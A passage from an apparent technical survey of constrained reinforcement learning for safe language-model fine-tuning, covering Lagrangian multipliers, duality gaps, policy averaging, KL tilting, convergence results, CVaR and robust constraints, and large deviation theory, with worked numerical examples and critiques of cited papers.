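After round 6 the weights are back at 0.92 and 0.96. The average over the cycle satisfies both constraints, but each of the six policies completely ignores one of the two places. A developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy will violate a constraint no matter when they stop. Averaging the multipliers doesn't help either, because at 0.92 and 0.91 the agent alternates between R₀ and R₁.

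Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 rounds of ten steps each. When λ₁ rose above 1 in round 989, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ jumped from 0 to 1. They also prove that the agent's whole trajectory satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one. Its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements. It applies to an agent that keeps updating its multipliers forever, and gives no guarantee for any single policy.

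Gradient training makes the swings larger. In a second simulation, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replaced the exact best policy with one small policy step per round. λ₁ passed 1 near round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000 because it first had to relearn under the new weights. Both λ₁ and the shortfall kept growing during the delay.

### Averaging policies

The obvious remedy is to keep every checkpoint and choose one at random for deployment. On average over the draw, this mixture satisfies the constraints. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that it requires storing all the intermediate policies, and that the guarantee covers the draw and not the policy actually drawn, which may violate a constraint badly. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard model of sequential problems like this one.)

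For an agent, the result also depends on what is averaged. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues define the average policy as the sum of the policies divided by their number, and state that actions drawn from it have the right long-run frequencies. That holds if the agent draws one of the policies and follows it for a long stretch. Suppose it averages the six policies' action probabilities in each place instead. It then takes each exit from R₀ with probability 1/2, but stays in R₁ or R₂ with probability only 1/6. It spends 45% of its time in R₀ and about 27% in each of the others, so it misses both floors. The left–right agent in the last section lost reward for the same reason. A language model that writes one response per prompt avoids this problem if the developer averages the probabilities of complete responses.

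Averaging the network weights of many checkpoints avoids storing thousands of copies of a language model, but it generally does not produce the average of their policies, because a policy is a nonlinear function of its weights. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and complies with probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), checkpoints at θ = −2 and θ = 6 comply 12% and 99.8% of the time. An equal mixture of the two complies 56% of the time, while the model with the average weight, θ = 2, complies 88% of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that finding one set of parameters that reproduces the average policy is a difficult problem in itself.

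### The multiplier as an input

State augmentation is a remedy that keeps the switching and makes use of it. The policy receives the multipliers as an additional input. Training samples many combinations of states and multipliers and trains the policy to maximise the reward weighted by those multipliers. The multipliers aren't updated during training, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. After deployment, the multipliers start at zero and follow the usual update rule, and the agent's behaviour changes with them.

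Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory. As long as it stays above zero, it equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall, so it records how much more time the agent needs to spend in each place. In the monitoring problem, memory can replace randomness. An agent that repeats the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ spends a third of its time in each place without choosing at random, but it has to remember where it went last.

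In a test of the method, an agent in a square with four regions had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All four requirements were met in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no reward beyond these requirements, so the test supports the claim that the method satisfies constraints but not the claim that it earns near-optimal reward.

In a chatbot, the method would have the odd effect of making the response to a dangerous request depend on how much harm the model's earlier conversations had caused. After a long run of harmless questions, the model's average harm would be below the limit, so it would comply. This is a legitimate way to satisfy a constraint on the long-run average, but anyone who objects to choosing at random between refusing and complying will object to this too.

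### How the KL term breaks the tie

The argument from deterministic optima fails once the objective contains a KL term, because the only maximiser is then the tilted policy, which is stochastic. The remaining question is how precisely λ determines the average cost.

Let C_x(π_λ) be the expected cost on prompt x. From the section on tilting, the log-probability of a response changes with λ at the rate (C_x(π_λ) − c(x, y))/β. Multiplying this by π_λ(y | x) gives the derivative of the probability itself, and so

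$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}C(\pi_\lambda)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)\,\big(C_x(\pi_\lambda)-c(x,y)\big)\Big]=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}(c(x,y))\big].$$

Expected cost therefore changes with λ at the rate −Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Differences in cost between prompts don't affect the rate, since reweighting responses cannot change which prompts users send. The rate is negative as long as some prompt has responses with different costs.

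With several costs, the same calculation shows that the i-th average cost changes at a rate of −Cov(c_i, c_j)/β as λ_j increases. If responses that avoid one harm tend to cause another, the covariance is negative, and a heavier weight on the first harm increases the second. In the earlier example about a named person, a heavier weight on privacy would make the model invent more details.

The formula divides by the KL coefficient β, so the policy is extremely sensitive to λ when β is small. The refuse–hedge–comply example shows this effect. With the same uniform reference policy as before, λ = 10 gives an average cost of 0.5 for every β.

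| β | Rate of change of average cost at λ = 10 | λ for an average cost of 0.9 | λ for an average cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | 7.32 | 12.68 |
| 0.1 | −2.5 | 9.78 | 10.22 |
| 0.01 | −25 | 9.978 | 10.022 |

The maximiser is unique in theory, but at β = 0.01 a change of less than half a percent in λ takes the model from almost always complying to almost always refusing. Du and colleagues criticise the guarantees of Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method for depending on the difference between the multiplier used and the optimal one. The sensitivity formula bounds the effect of that difference on the average cost. Because a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, an error of Δλ changes the average cost by at most Δλ/(4β) times the squared range of costs.

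Sensitivity also determines whether an adapted multiplier converges. If training finds the exact tilt after every update, each plain update with step size η multiplies a small error in λ by about 1 − η Var(c)/β, so the error shrinks if η Var(c)/β is below 2. Without a KL term, a step size of 0.4 made λ alternate between 9.9 and 10.1 in this example. At β = 0.1, the same step size takes λ from 9.9 to 9.992 and then to 10.000. At β = 0.01, λ again alternates between roughly 9.9 and 10.1, even though the KL term makes the solution unique.

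Lu and colleagues break ties in sequential problems by adding a small bonus for entropy, or randomness in the agent's choices. The Lagrangian then has a unique maximiser for every λ. In the monitoring problem, all policies earn the same reward at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, so even the smallest bonus selects the fair coin, which has the most entropy. An entropy bonus generally also shifts the optimum somewhat. A KL term does not have this drawback in RLHF, because the developer wants it in the objective anyway.

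### When the last policy converges

Real training takes small steps on the policy and on λ rather than computing the exact tilt, and these steps can circle around even a unique solution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which one player chooses x to maximise σxy and the other chooses y to minimise it. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²σ²) per step. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step, or by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps.

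This problem has no KL term, so it doesn't establish that plain updates must fail in RLHF. Li and colleagues' second example includes a KL term with β = 0.05. A model chooses between two responses and may give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, the plain updates diverged. The variance of the cost at the solution is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a linear approximation shows that simultaneous updates spiral inwards near the solution if the multiplier's step size is below β/Var(c), which is about 0.24 here. The updates therefore diverged because the steps were large and the KL coefficient was small.

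Li and colleagues' remedy is an optimistic primal–dual method. In each round, it predicts the next policy and multiplier, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the predictions in place of the current values. Their language-model experiment changes only the multiplier update, which uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the excess cost has just fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, the update uses 0.3, so the multiplier stops rising sooner.

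Their main theorem concerns the last policy and not an average. It assumes

- that training can reach every random policy and compute expectations exactly,
- that some policy satisfies all constraints with room to spare,
- that all scores are bounded, and
- that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0.

Under these assumptions, it claims that the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, plus the squared error in the multipliers, shrinks geometrically. With one constraint and scores no larger than 1, each round would multiply this sum by at most 3/(3 + β) when β is small. At that rate, halving it would take about 42 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 2,080 at β = 0.001.

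However, the proof contains an error. One step uses a lower bound on the squared distance between the predicted and actual multipliers that can be positive when the distance is zero, and no choice of the constants in that step fixes this. The theorem also cannot hold as stated with several constraints. The duplicated cost model from the last section can satisfy all the assumptions, but it has many optimal pairs of multipliers, and no sequence can converge to all of them. The geometric rate is therefore a conjecture for now, although the optimistic method did converge in the two-response example.

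Li and colleagues extend the result to neural networks and claim convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood grows with the error of each policy step divided by powers of p_min. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, p_min is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the bound is useless for language models. Li and colleagues also infer from strict feasibility alone that there is no duality gap within the network's set of policies, but the deterministic refuse–hedge–comply example shows that this does not follow.

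Their test on a 7-billion-parameter model is more encouraging but limited. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the plain one on both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes at which plain training is unstable. They used 0.5 for the logarithm of λ, compared with 0.04 in the second round of *Safe RLHF*. The test therefore shows that the optimistic version tolerates large steps better, but not that it has an advantage when step sizes are well chosen.

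The theory is more developed for general sequential problems. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that the last policy converges under two methods, one that regularises both the policy and the multiplier and an optimistic one with a geometric rate. Lu and colleagues point out that these results cover only a single constraint, and that the geometric rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. Many proofs in this area also assume that the agent has a positive probability of starting in each state. A language model's state is the text so far, so this assumption would require that some responses start from each possible partial text.

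Lu and colleagues prove convergence of the last policy for several constraints without that assumption. Their method combines the entropy bonus with a slight pull of the multipliers towards zero and, after a careful start, takes one policy step per multiplier update. The number of policy steps needed to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^{3.5}, so halving ε takes about eleven times as many steps. Solving the policy problem accurately before each multiplier update reduces the exponent to 2. Their guarantees cover small problems in which the policy has a separate entry for each state and action, and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of fixed features. They do not cover fine-tuned language models, whose features also change during training.

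## Restricted policies and limits that are not averages

The zero-gap proof requires that every mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, and that every constrained quantity is an average over responses. Language models may not meet the first condition, because training searches over the weights of one network, and mixing two sets of weights does not mix the resulting policies. Some natural safety limits do not meet the second, such as a limit on the mean cost of the worst tenth of responses.

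### A network that cannot flip a coin

In the refuse–hedge–comply example, the rewards were 0, 4 and 10, the costs were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the limit was 0.5. Suppose the model is a network with one trainable weight θ, which gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^{−θ}, e³ and e^{θ}. At θ = −10 it refuses 99.9% of the time, and at θ = 10 it complies 99.9% of the time. Averaging these two weights gives θ = 0, where the model hedges 91% of the time. Choosing between the two models by coin flip would almost never produce a hedge, and no value of θ reproduces that mixture.

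The average cost is 0.5 plus half the difference between the probabilities of complying and refusing, so the network meets the limit only if θ ≤ 0. Without a KL term, the best allowed weight is θ = 0, which gives an average reward of 4.09. The best Lagrangian bound is 5, at λ = 10. At that penalty weight, the Lagrangian equals 5 minus the probability of hedging, so maximising it drives θ towards either extreme and away from the constrained optimum. The model is random at every θ, but the gap remains because the network cannot represent the mixtures that would close it.

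A KL term can close this gap. Take the model at θ = 0 as the reference policy.

| KL coefficient β | Best value within the limit | Best bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.09 | 5.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 4.09 | 4.69 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |

At β = 1, moving to either extreme raises the KL term by more than it raises the penalised reward, so θ = 0 is optimal at λ = 10. For unrestricted policies the KL term only broke ties, but here it determines whether there is a gap.

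### A bound on the gap for trained networks

How large can the gap be for a network that represents most policies fairly well? Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, give an upper bound. Let P_Θ be the best objective within the limits among the policies that a network can represent, and D_Θ the best bound that any multipliers give for those policies. Their Theorem 1 is

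$$0\;\le\;D_\Theta-P_\Theta\;\le\;\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda_\nu\|_1\big)\,\nu.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the largest size of any reward r(x, y) or of any single response's slack, d_i − c_i(x, y).
- β is the KL coefficient.
- ν measures how badly the network approximates arbitrary policies. For every policy π there must be network weights whose policy differs from π by at most ν on every prompt. This applies both to the sum of absolute differences in probability (the ℓ₁ distance) and to the KL divergence from the reference policy.
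- λ_ν is the vector of best multipliers for unrestricted policies when every limit is tighter by Mν, and ‖λ_ν‖₁ is the sum of its entries.

If M = 10, β = 0.1, ν = 0.01 and the multipliers sum to 2, the bound is (10 + 0.1 + 20) × 0.01, or about 0.3, while rewards can range over 20 units.

The proof compares the network with an unrestricted policy that has some room to spare. Let π_ν be the best unrestricted policy that satisfies every limit with at least Mν of slack, and let V_ν be its objective. There is no gap for this tightened problem, so the maximum of the original Lagrangian at λ_ν is V_ν + Mν‖λ_ν‖₁. A network can represent only some of the unrestricted policies, so its own maximum is no higher:

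$$D_\Theta\;\le\;V_\nu+M\nu\|\lambda_\nu\|_1.$$

By assumption, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of π_ν. Switching to that setting changes each average slack by at most Mν, which is the amount held in reserve, so the network's policy still satisfies the limits. Its average reward is at most Mν lower and its KL penalty at most βν higher. Therefore

$$P_\Theta\;\ge\;V_\nu-(M+\beta)\,\nu,$$

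and subtracting the two inequalities gives the theorem.

The multipliers in the bound can be large. In the LARA calibration, λ reached 17.37 as the limit approached the lowest achievable cost. With that value in place of 2, the bound in the numerical example rises from 0.3 to about 1.8. Keeping the bound small under such limits therefore requires a much more flexible network.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that some maximiser of the Lagrangian at the network's best multipliers satisfies all the limits. The bound does not need this claim, which does not follow when there are two limits. One maximiser might have slacks of 1 and −1 and another −1 and 1. Their slacks would average to zero, but each maximiser would break a limit. The theorem bounds a difference in value and does not guarantee that penalised training returns an allowed policy.

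For the policy itself, they prove weaker bounds under further assumptions. Suppose a developer computes the best multipliers λ\* for unrestricted policies and then trains the network on that penalised score. Each average cost then differs from that of the unrestricted optimum by at most

$$\sqrt{2L\,\big(M+\beta+M\|\lambda^*\|_1\big)\,\nu},$$

where L is the largest curvature of the dual function. With one limit, the curvature is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. If that variance reaches at most 1, L is 10 in the numerical example and the bound is about 2.5. So an error of 0.3 in value is compatible with missing the limit by 2.5, because of the square root and the small β. The bound for multipliers tuned on the network's own outputs is looser still.

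### Can one network approximate every policy?

Zhang and colleagues say a small ν is reasonable because large transformers are universal approximators and aligned models usually stay close to their reference policy. But universal approximation concerns what networks can do as they grow, so it doesn't give a value of ν for a network of fixed size.

A counting argument shows how demanding the assumption is. Given two fixed responses, there are 2^N deterministic policies that choose one of them for each of N prompts. Any two of these policies have an ℓ₁ distance of 2 on some prompt. If ν is below 1, no setting of the weights can approximate two of them at once, so the network needs at least 2^N settings. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has about 2 to the power 10¹¹ settings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. For the assumption to cover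 all of them, ν must be at least 1.

The theorem also assumes that some network policy has an average slack above Mν in every constraint. No average slack can exceed M, so ν must be below 1. The two assumptions therefore contradict each other for a real language model over all possible prompts. The counting argument doesn't apply to a training set of 30,000 prompts, but the guarantee then covers only those prompts.

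The proof needs a much weaker assumption than the theorem makes. The network only has to approximate one policy, π_ν, on average over prompts. That policy is a tilt of the reference policy, from which the network starts. This gives some support to the argument about staying close to the reference, since the network doesn't have to learn arbitrary behaviour on arbitrary prompts.

It also helps to measure the two kinds of error separately. Suppose π_ν always gives a response that has probability e^{−200} under the reference policy, which is quite possible for a long text. A network that gives this response 99.5% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy has an ℓ₁ error of only 0.01, but its KL divergence is off by about 1. Taking the larger error as ν makes the bound 30.1 in the earlier example. If ν₁ is the ℓ₁ error and ν_KL the error in the divergence, the same proof, with limits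 tightened by Mν₁, gives

$$D_\Theta-P_\Theta\;\le\;M\,(1+\|\lambda\|_1)\,\nu_1+\beta\,\nu_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

which is about 0.4.

A large value of this bound is not evidence of a gap. In the one-weight network, the ℓ₁ distance from the fair coin flip between refusing and complying is about 1.8 at θ = 0 and never falls much below 1, yet the gap is zero at β = 1. A developer could also freeze two models and train only the probability of using each. This family excludes nearly every policy, but it has no gap if one of its policies stays strictly within the limit, because it contains all mixtures of its policies.

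The earlier theorem of Paternain and colleagues for sequential problems has no KL term. It includes an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because small errors at each step accumulate along an agent's path. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this factor is 100. The theorem compares the network's best bound with the best value for unrestricted policies, so it doesn't directly limit the gap within the network's own set of policies.

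They also varied how flexible the policy was in their river-crossing task by forcing the agent to use the same action probabilities throughout a block of grid cells. The measured gap grew with block size, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful route. This agrees with the theory, but the blocks were much cruder than the restrictions a large language model imposes.

### Greedy decoding

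Developers can also restrict the policy after training. In greedy decoding, the system always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same response to the same prompt every time. Mixtures are then impossible, and a model that met its limit in training may break it in use.

With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the tilted policy in the refuse–hedge–comply example refuses and complies equally often at λ = 10. At λ = 9.9 its average cost is 0.52, barely above the limit, but complying is the most probable response, so greedy decoding always complies, at a cost of 1. At λ = 10.1 greedy decoding always refuses, and there is no λ at which it hedges.

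This is true in general of responses that maximise no weighted sum. The most probable response under the tilt (4) is the one that maximises

$$r(y)-\lambda c(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

A deterministic policy that always gives y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the reference policy, so this expression is exactly its penalised score. Picking the most probable complete response from a perfectly trained model therefore returns the best deterministic policy for that λ, and with it the gap for deterministic policies. (Choosing greedily token by token may miss the most probable complete response, which adds a further error.)

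Requiring a deterministic policy usually does little damage when there are many prompts. If the policy may be random, maximising the adjusted reward r + β log π_ref under one average limit is a linear program. It has one equation for each of the N prompts, requiring that prompt's probabilities to add up to one, and one further constraint for the limit. Some optimal solution has at most N + 1 positive probabilities. Every prompt needs at least one, so at most one prompt receives two responses and the policy is deterministic on all the others.

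If the policy always gives the response that counts less toward the limit on that one prompt, it stays within the limit and loses at most the prompt's probability times the difference in adjusted reward. The gap for deterministic policies is therefore no larger than the probability of the most common prompt times the largest such difference. For 101 equally common copies of the refuse–hedge–comply prompt without a KL term, this bound is about 0.1, while the actual gap was below 0.01.

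The same count works for sequential problems, with a balance equation for each state. Under m limits, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most m states. But every path may pass through one of those states, and removing the randomness there can greatly reduce the reward. Finding the best deterministic policy is also harder than solving a linear program. Even with one response per prompt, it is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing indivisible items under a budget.

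### Limits on the probability of harm

A developer may prefer to cap how often the model gives an unsafe response. The probability of an unsafe response is the expected value of the indicator in (6), so it is linear in π. A cap of 1% therefore has a zero gap for unrestricted policies, as long as some policy that the reference allows is unsafe less often than that. In the three-response example, a penalty of about 6.9 applied only to the unsafe response gave it a probability of 1%. The resulting policy is optimal for that cap, and an infinite weight was needed only for a cap of exactly zero.

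In longer interactions, a limit on the average share of unsafe steps permits some harm in every run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise this objection in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* and instead require an agent to remain safe throughout a run of T + 1 steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

This limit lies between two limits on averages. If the expected share of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1), the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. Conversely, if at most a fraction δ of runs contain an unsafe step, the expected share of unsafe steps is at most δ. The two average limits differ by δT/(T + 1), and Chen and colleagues use this to show that

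$$\text{duality gap}\;\le\;\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where λ̂ is the best multiplier for the stricter average limit. For a single step, T is zero and the bound is zero, as it should be. For ten-turn conversations of which at most 1% may contain an unsafe response, a multiplier of 50 would give a bound of 0.45. Reducing δ shrinks the bound only if λ̂ doesn't rise just as quickly.

The gap should vanish in a conversation. Chen and colleagues consider agents that act on the current state alone, which may not show whether the agent has already been unsafe. A chatbot that reads the whole conversation can detect this. One can then assign a cost of 1 at the end of every conversation that contains an unsafe response, and the expected value of this cost is an ordinary average. The context also shows which turn it is. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires this because it relies on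 a zero-gap theorem for discounted problems, which carries over to a fixed number of steps only if the policy may depend on the step.

### The worst tenth of responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the severity of unsafe responses, which a cap on their probability does not. At the 10% level, it is the mean of the worst 10% of costs. A limit on CVaR is attractive for safety because it prevents many harmless responses from offsetting a few terrible ones, but CVaR is not linear in π.

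Suppose one policy always has a cost of 5. Another has a cost of 10 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, so half of its worst tenth costs 10 and half costs nothing. Both have a CVaR of 5. Their even mixture has a cost of 10 in 2.5% of cases, 5 in 50% and 0 in the rest. Its worst tenth consists of the 2.5% at 10 and another 7.5% at 5, and the mean is

$$\frac{0.025\times10+0.075\times5}{0.1}=6.25.$$

Under a limit of 5, both policies are allowed but their mixture is not, so the allowed set is not convex. The worst tenth of the mixture consists of the worst cases overall, which need not come equally from the two policies, so its mean is at least the average of the means of the two policies' own worst tenths.

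CVaR is a convex measure of risk in finance, where an investor who holds half of each of two portfolios averages their losses in every scenario. This convexity doesn't carry over to a model that chooses at random between two policies, because the user receives only one of the two responses and the costs aren't averaged in any particular case.

The resulting gap can be large even if every random policy is allowed. Suppose a model can refuse, with reward 0 and cost 0, or answer, with reward 10 and cost 5, and the limit on CVaR is 2.5. If it answers with probability s below 10%, its CVaR is 50s, so it may answer only 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Once s reaches 10%, the CVaR stays at 5. The Lagrangian with penalty weight λ is therefore highest at one of the extremes, where it equals 2.5λ for always refusing and 10 − 2.5λ for always answering. The best bound is 5, at λ = 2, so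 the gap is 4.5.

An auxiliary threshold τ restores linearity. A standard formula for CVaR at the 10% level is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(\pi)=\min_\tau\Big\{\tau+10\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\max(0,\,c-\tau)\big]\Big\}.$$

If τ is the cost at which the worst tenth begins, the expression in braces is τ plus the mean excess over τ within that tenth, which is the CVaR. Any other τ gives at least as large a value. For a fixed τ, the expression is linear in π, so requiring it to be at most d is an ordinary average constraint on a reshaped cost. With unrestricted policies and strict feasibility, that constraint has no gap, and with a KL term its solution is the tilt

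$$\pi_{\lambda,\tau}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-10\lambda\max(0,\,c(y)-\tau)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Responses with costs below τ carry no penalty, and above τ the penalty rises in proportion to the excess.

In the refuse-or-answer example, τ = 0 allows the model to answer 5% of the time, and the best bound for this constraint is 0.5, at λ = 0.2, so there is no duality gap. A poor choice of τ is still safe, because the expression in braces is never below the CVaR, but it lowers the achievable reward. With τ = 2, for example, the model may answer only 1.7% of the time.

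The set of policies that satisfy the CVaR limit is thus a union of convex sets, one for each threshold τ. In the first example, the constant policy satisfies a limit of 5 only with τ = 5, while the policy with occasional costs of 10 needs a τ of at most 0, so no single τ works for both. A developer can solve the problem by trying a range of thresholds, finding the best λ for each and keeping the best result. This one-dimensional search may have several local optima.

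### Worst cases over uncertain dynamics

An agent may also have to meet its limits without knowing exactly how its environment responds. Robust constrained reinforcement learning evaluates each policy under the worst environment in a given set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this worst-case evaluation creates a duality gap.

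An agent starts in state s₀, where it has two actions. Action a₀ keeps it there. Action a₁ keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to s₁, from which it returns to s₀ at the next step. The exact value of p is unknown, but it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent earns one unit of the main reward for each step in s₀ and one unit of a second reward for each step in s₁, with a discount factor of 0.5. It must maximise the worst-case total of the main reward while keeping the worst-case total of the second at or above a floor ρ.

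The two worst cases are different. The main reward is lowest at p = 0.25, when a₁ often takes the agent away from s₀. The second is lowest at p = 0.75, when a₁ seldom takes it to s₁. If the agent chooses a₁ with probability q whenever it is in s₀, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give worst-case totals of

$$V_0=\frac{16}{8+3q},\qquad V_1=\frac{2q}{8+q}.$$

Eliminating q gives V₀ = (2 − V₁)/(1 + V₁). This curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is the kind of shape that produces a duality gap.

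Ma and colleagues set ρ = 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but these numbers do not work. V₁ is at most 2/9, even if the agent always chooses a₁, so no policy meets a floor of 1. Their figures also put the constrained value above the dual bound, which weak duality rules out. The example works with a floor of ρ = 0.1. The agent then needs q = 8/19, and its constrained value is 19/11, or about 1.727. The best dual bound is 193/110, or about 1.755, so the gap is 3/110. By the same formulas, the gap shrinks as the agent learns more about p.

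| Range of p | Constrained value | Best bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.727 | 1.755 | 0.027 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.854 | 1.862 | 0.008 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.879 | 1.883 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 exactly | 1.900 | 1.900 | 0 |

If p is known, every step adds one unit to exactly one of the two totals, so they always add up to 2, the curve is a straight line, and the gap is zero. If p is unknown, the gap is less than 2% of the constrained value even at its widest. The repaired example therefore proves that robust problems can have a gap, but not that the gap is usually large. Ma and colleagues add that a gap does not rule out convergence of methods that adapt the multipliers.

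The gap also depends on when the agent randomises. Ma and colleagues report that strong duality holds again if the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round and follows it for the whole round. In the example, the agent would always choose a₀ in 55% of rounds and always choose a₁ in the other 45%. This meets the floor exactly and attains the bound of 1.755. With known dynamics, some policy that randomises at every step would produce the same visit frequencies. Here that policy would depend on p, which the agent doesn't know.

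For a model that gives one response per prompt, taking the worst case over several possible cost models creates no gap. Requiring the highest of their average costs to stay within d is the same as limiting each average to d, and any mixture of two policies that meet these limits also meets them. The same applies if the developer is unsure which prompts users will send and sets a limit for each candidate prompt distribution. CVaR can create a gap because it is the lowest of several averages, one for each τ. Two policies can each meet the limit at a different τ while their mixture exceeds it at every τ.

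## Long outputs conditioned on several averages at once

A long report or an agent's transcript consists of many steps, and a developer may want to limit the share of harmful steps in every output. The zero-gap theorem for average constraints does not cover this limit, because the theorem concerns averages over outputs rather than over the steps of one output. If the steps are independent, penalties with one weight per limit still have the same effect as the limits, but there may be no such weights if every step depends on something fixed at the start, such as how far the model will comply. Both results come from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the number of terms grows.

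### Rate functions

Suppose a model gives n independent responses to one prompt, following the reference policy each time. Their average cost will usually lie near its expected value. The probability of any other average m falls exponentially with n:

$$P(\text{average}\approx m)\;\approx\;e^{-nI(m)}.$$

The rate function I is zero at the expected value and positive elsewhere. *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (Touchette, 2014) explains that the approximation only has to be right to first order in the exponent, so it ignores factors that change more slowly than exponentially.

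For an event that happens with probability p in each trial, the rate of seeing it in a share a of the trials is

$$k(a,p)=a\ln\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

For a fair coin, the rate k(0.7, 0.5) is about 0.082, so the probability of 70% heads is roughly e⁻⁸ in 100 tosses and e⁻⁸² in 1,000. The same definition works for several averages at once, and the rates of two independent events add.

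### From a limit on a batch to a tilt

The formula for k is the KL divergence between two coins with probabilities a and p. Sanov's theorem generalizes this to responses sampled from π_ref, where the probability that n responses occur in proportions q is roughly exp(−n KL(q‖π_ref)). Given that a batch meets limits on its average reward and cost, its proportions are almost certainly close to those with the smallest divergence among all that meet the limits, because these are exponentially more likely than the rest.

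This is the Gibbs conditioning principle. Minimising the divergence under limits on averages is problem (2) with β = 1 and no reward in the objective, so its solution is a tilt with one parameter per limit:

$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\lambda_r\,r(y)-\lambda_c\,c(y)\big). \tag{8}$$

*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) outlines a proof of where the exponential comes from. If the first response has a high cost, the other n − 1 responses must have a slightly lower average cost for the batch to stay within its limit. This reduction is of order 1/n, but it applies to n − 1 responses, so it multiplies the probability by a factor that does not vanish as n grows, exp(−λ_c c), where −λ_c is the slope of the rate function at the limit.

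In the three-response example, the refusal, the careful answer and the full answer had costs of −2, −1 and 1 and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If we discard every batch whose average cost is above −1, no unsafe response survives in batches of two, because even a full answer paired with a refusal averages −0.5. In batches of three, a full answer can survive alongside two refusals, and 11% of the surviving responses are unsafe. As batches grow, the proportions approach 42% refusals, 37% careful answers and 21% full answers, which is the tilt with λ_c ≈ 0.54. Larger batches therefore let more unsafe responses through, even though every surviving batch meets the limit.

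If every response must instead be safe, the surviving responses are 40% refusals and 60% careful answers at any batch size. This mix is the reference policy conditioned on each response being safe. A penalty therefore matches a hard limit on a large batch's average, but not a hard limit on each response.

The first of three conditions that matter for what follows concerns the set of allowed proportions. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states the principle for convex sets, and limits on averages always give convex sets. Polson and Zantedeschi add that if several proportions tie for the smallest divergence, the conditioned responses can follow a mixture of them.

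The responses can answer different prompts. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) treats independent variables with different distributions and tilts them all by one parameter, just as a limit on the average over all prompts requires a single λ. But tilting approximates conditioning only if no small group of prompts dominates the total. When costs are normally distributed, conditioning on their sum reduces the variance of each cost, while tilting leaves it unchanged. If one prompt accounts for half the total variance, conditioning halves the variance of its cost.

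Independence is the condition that long outputs are most likely to violate. The abstract of *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* describes a result for exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on the order of the terms, but the paper's main theorem assumes independent draws. The difference matters because an exchangeable sequence can contain a hidden random choice that affects every term.

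### Memory that fades

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) starts with a memoryless language model, whose tokens are independent, and a reward that is a sum over tokens. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions may not reflect real use. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) allow each token to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward to depend on neighbouring contexts. They prove that the average reward still has a rate function.

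They also compare the tilt with best-of-N sampling, the selection method that LARA used with N = 20. If N grows as e^{δm} with the output length m, the divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero. At δ = 0.1 and m = 100, N is about 22,000.

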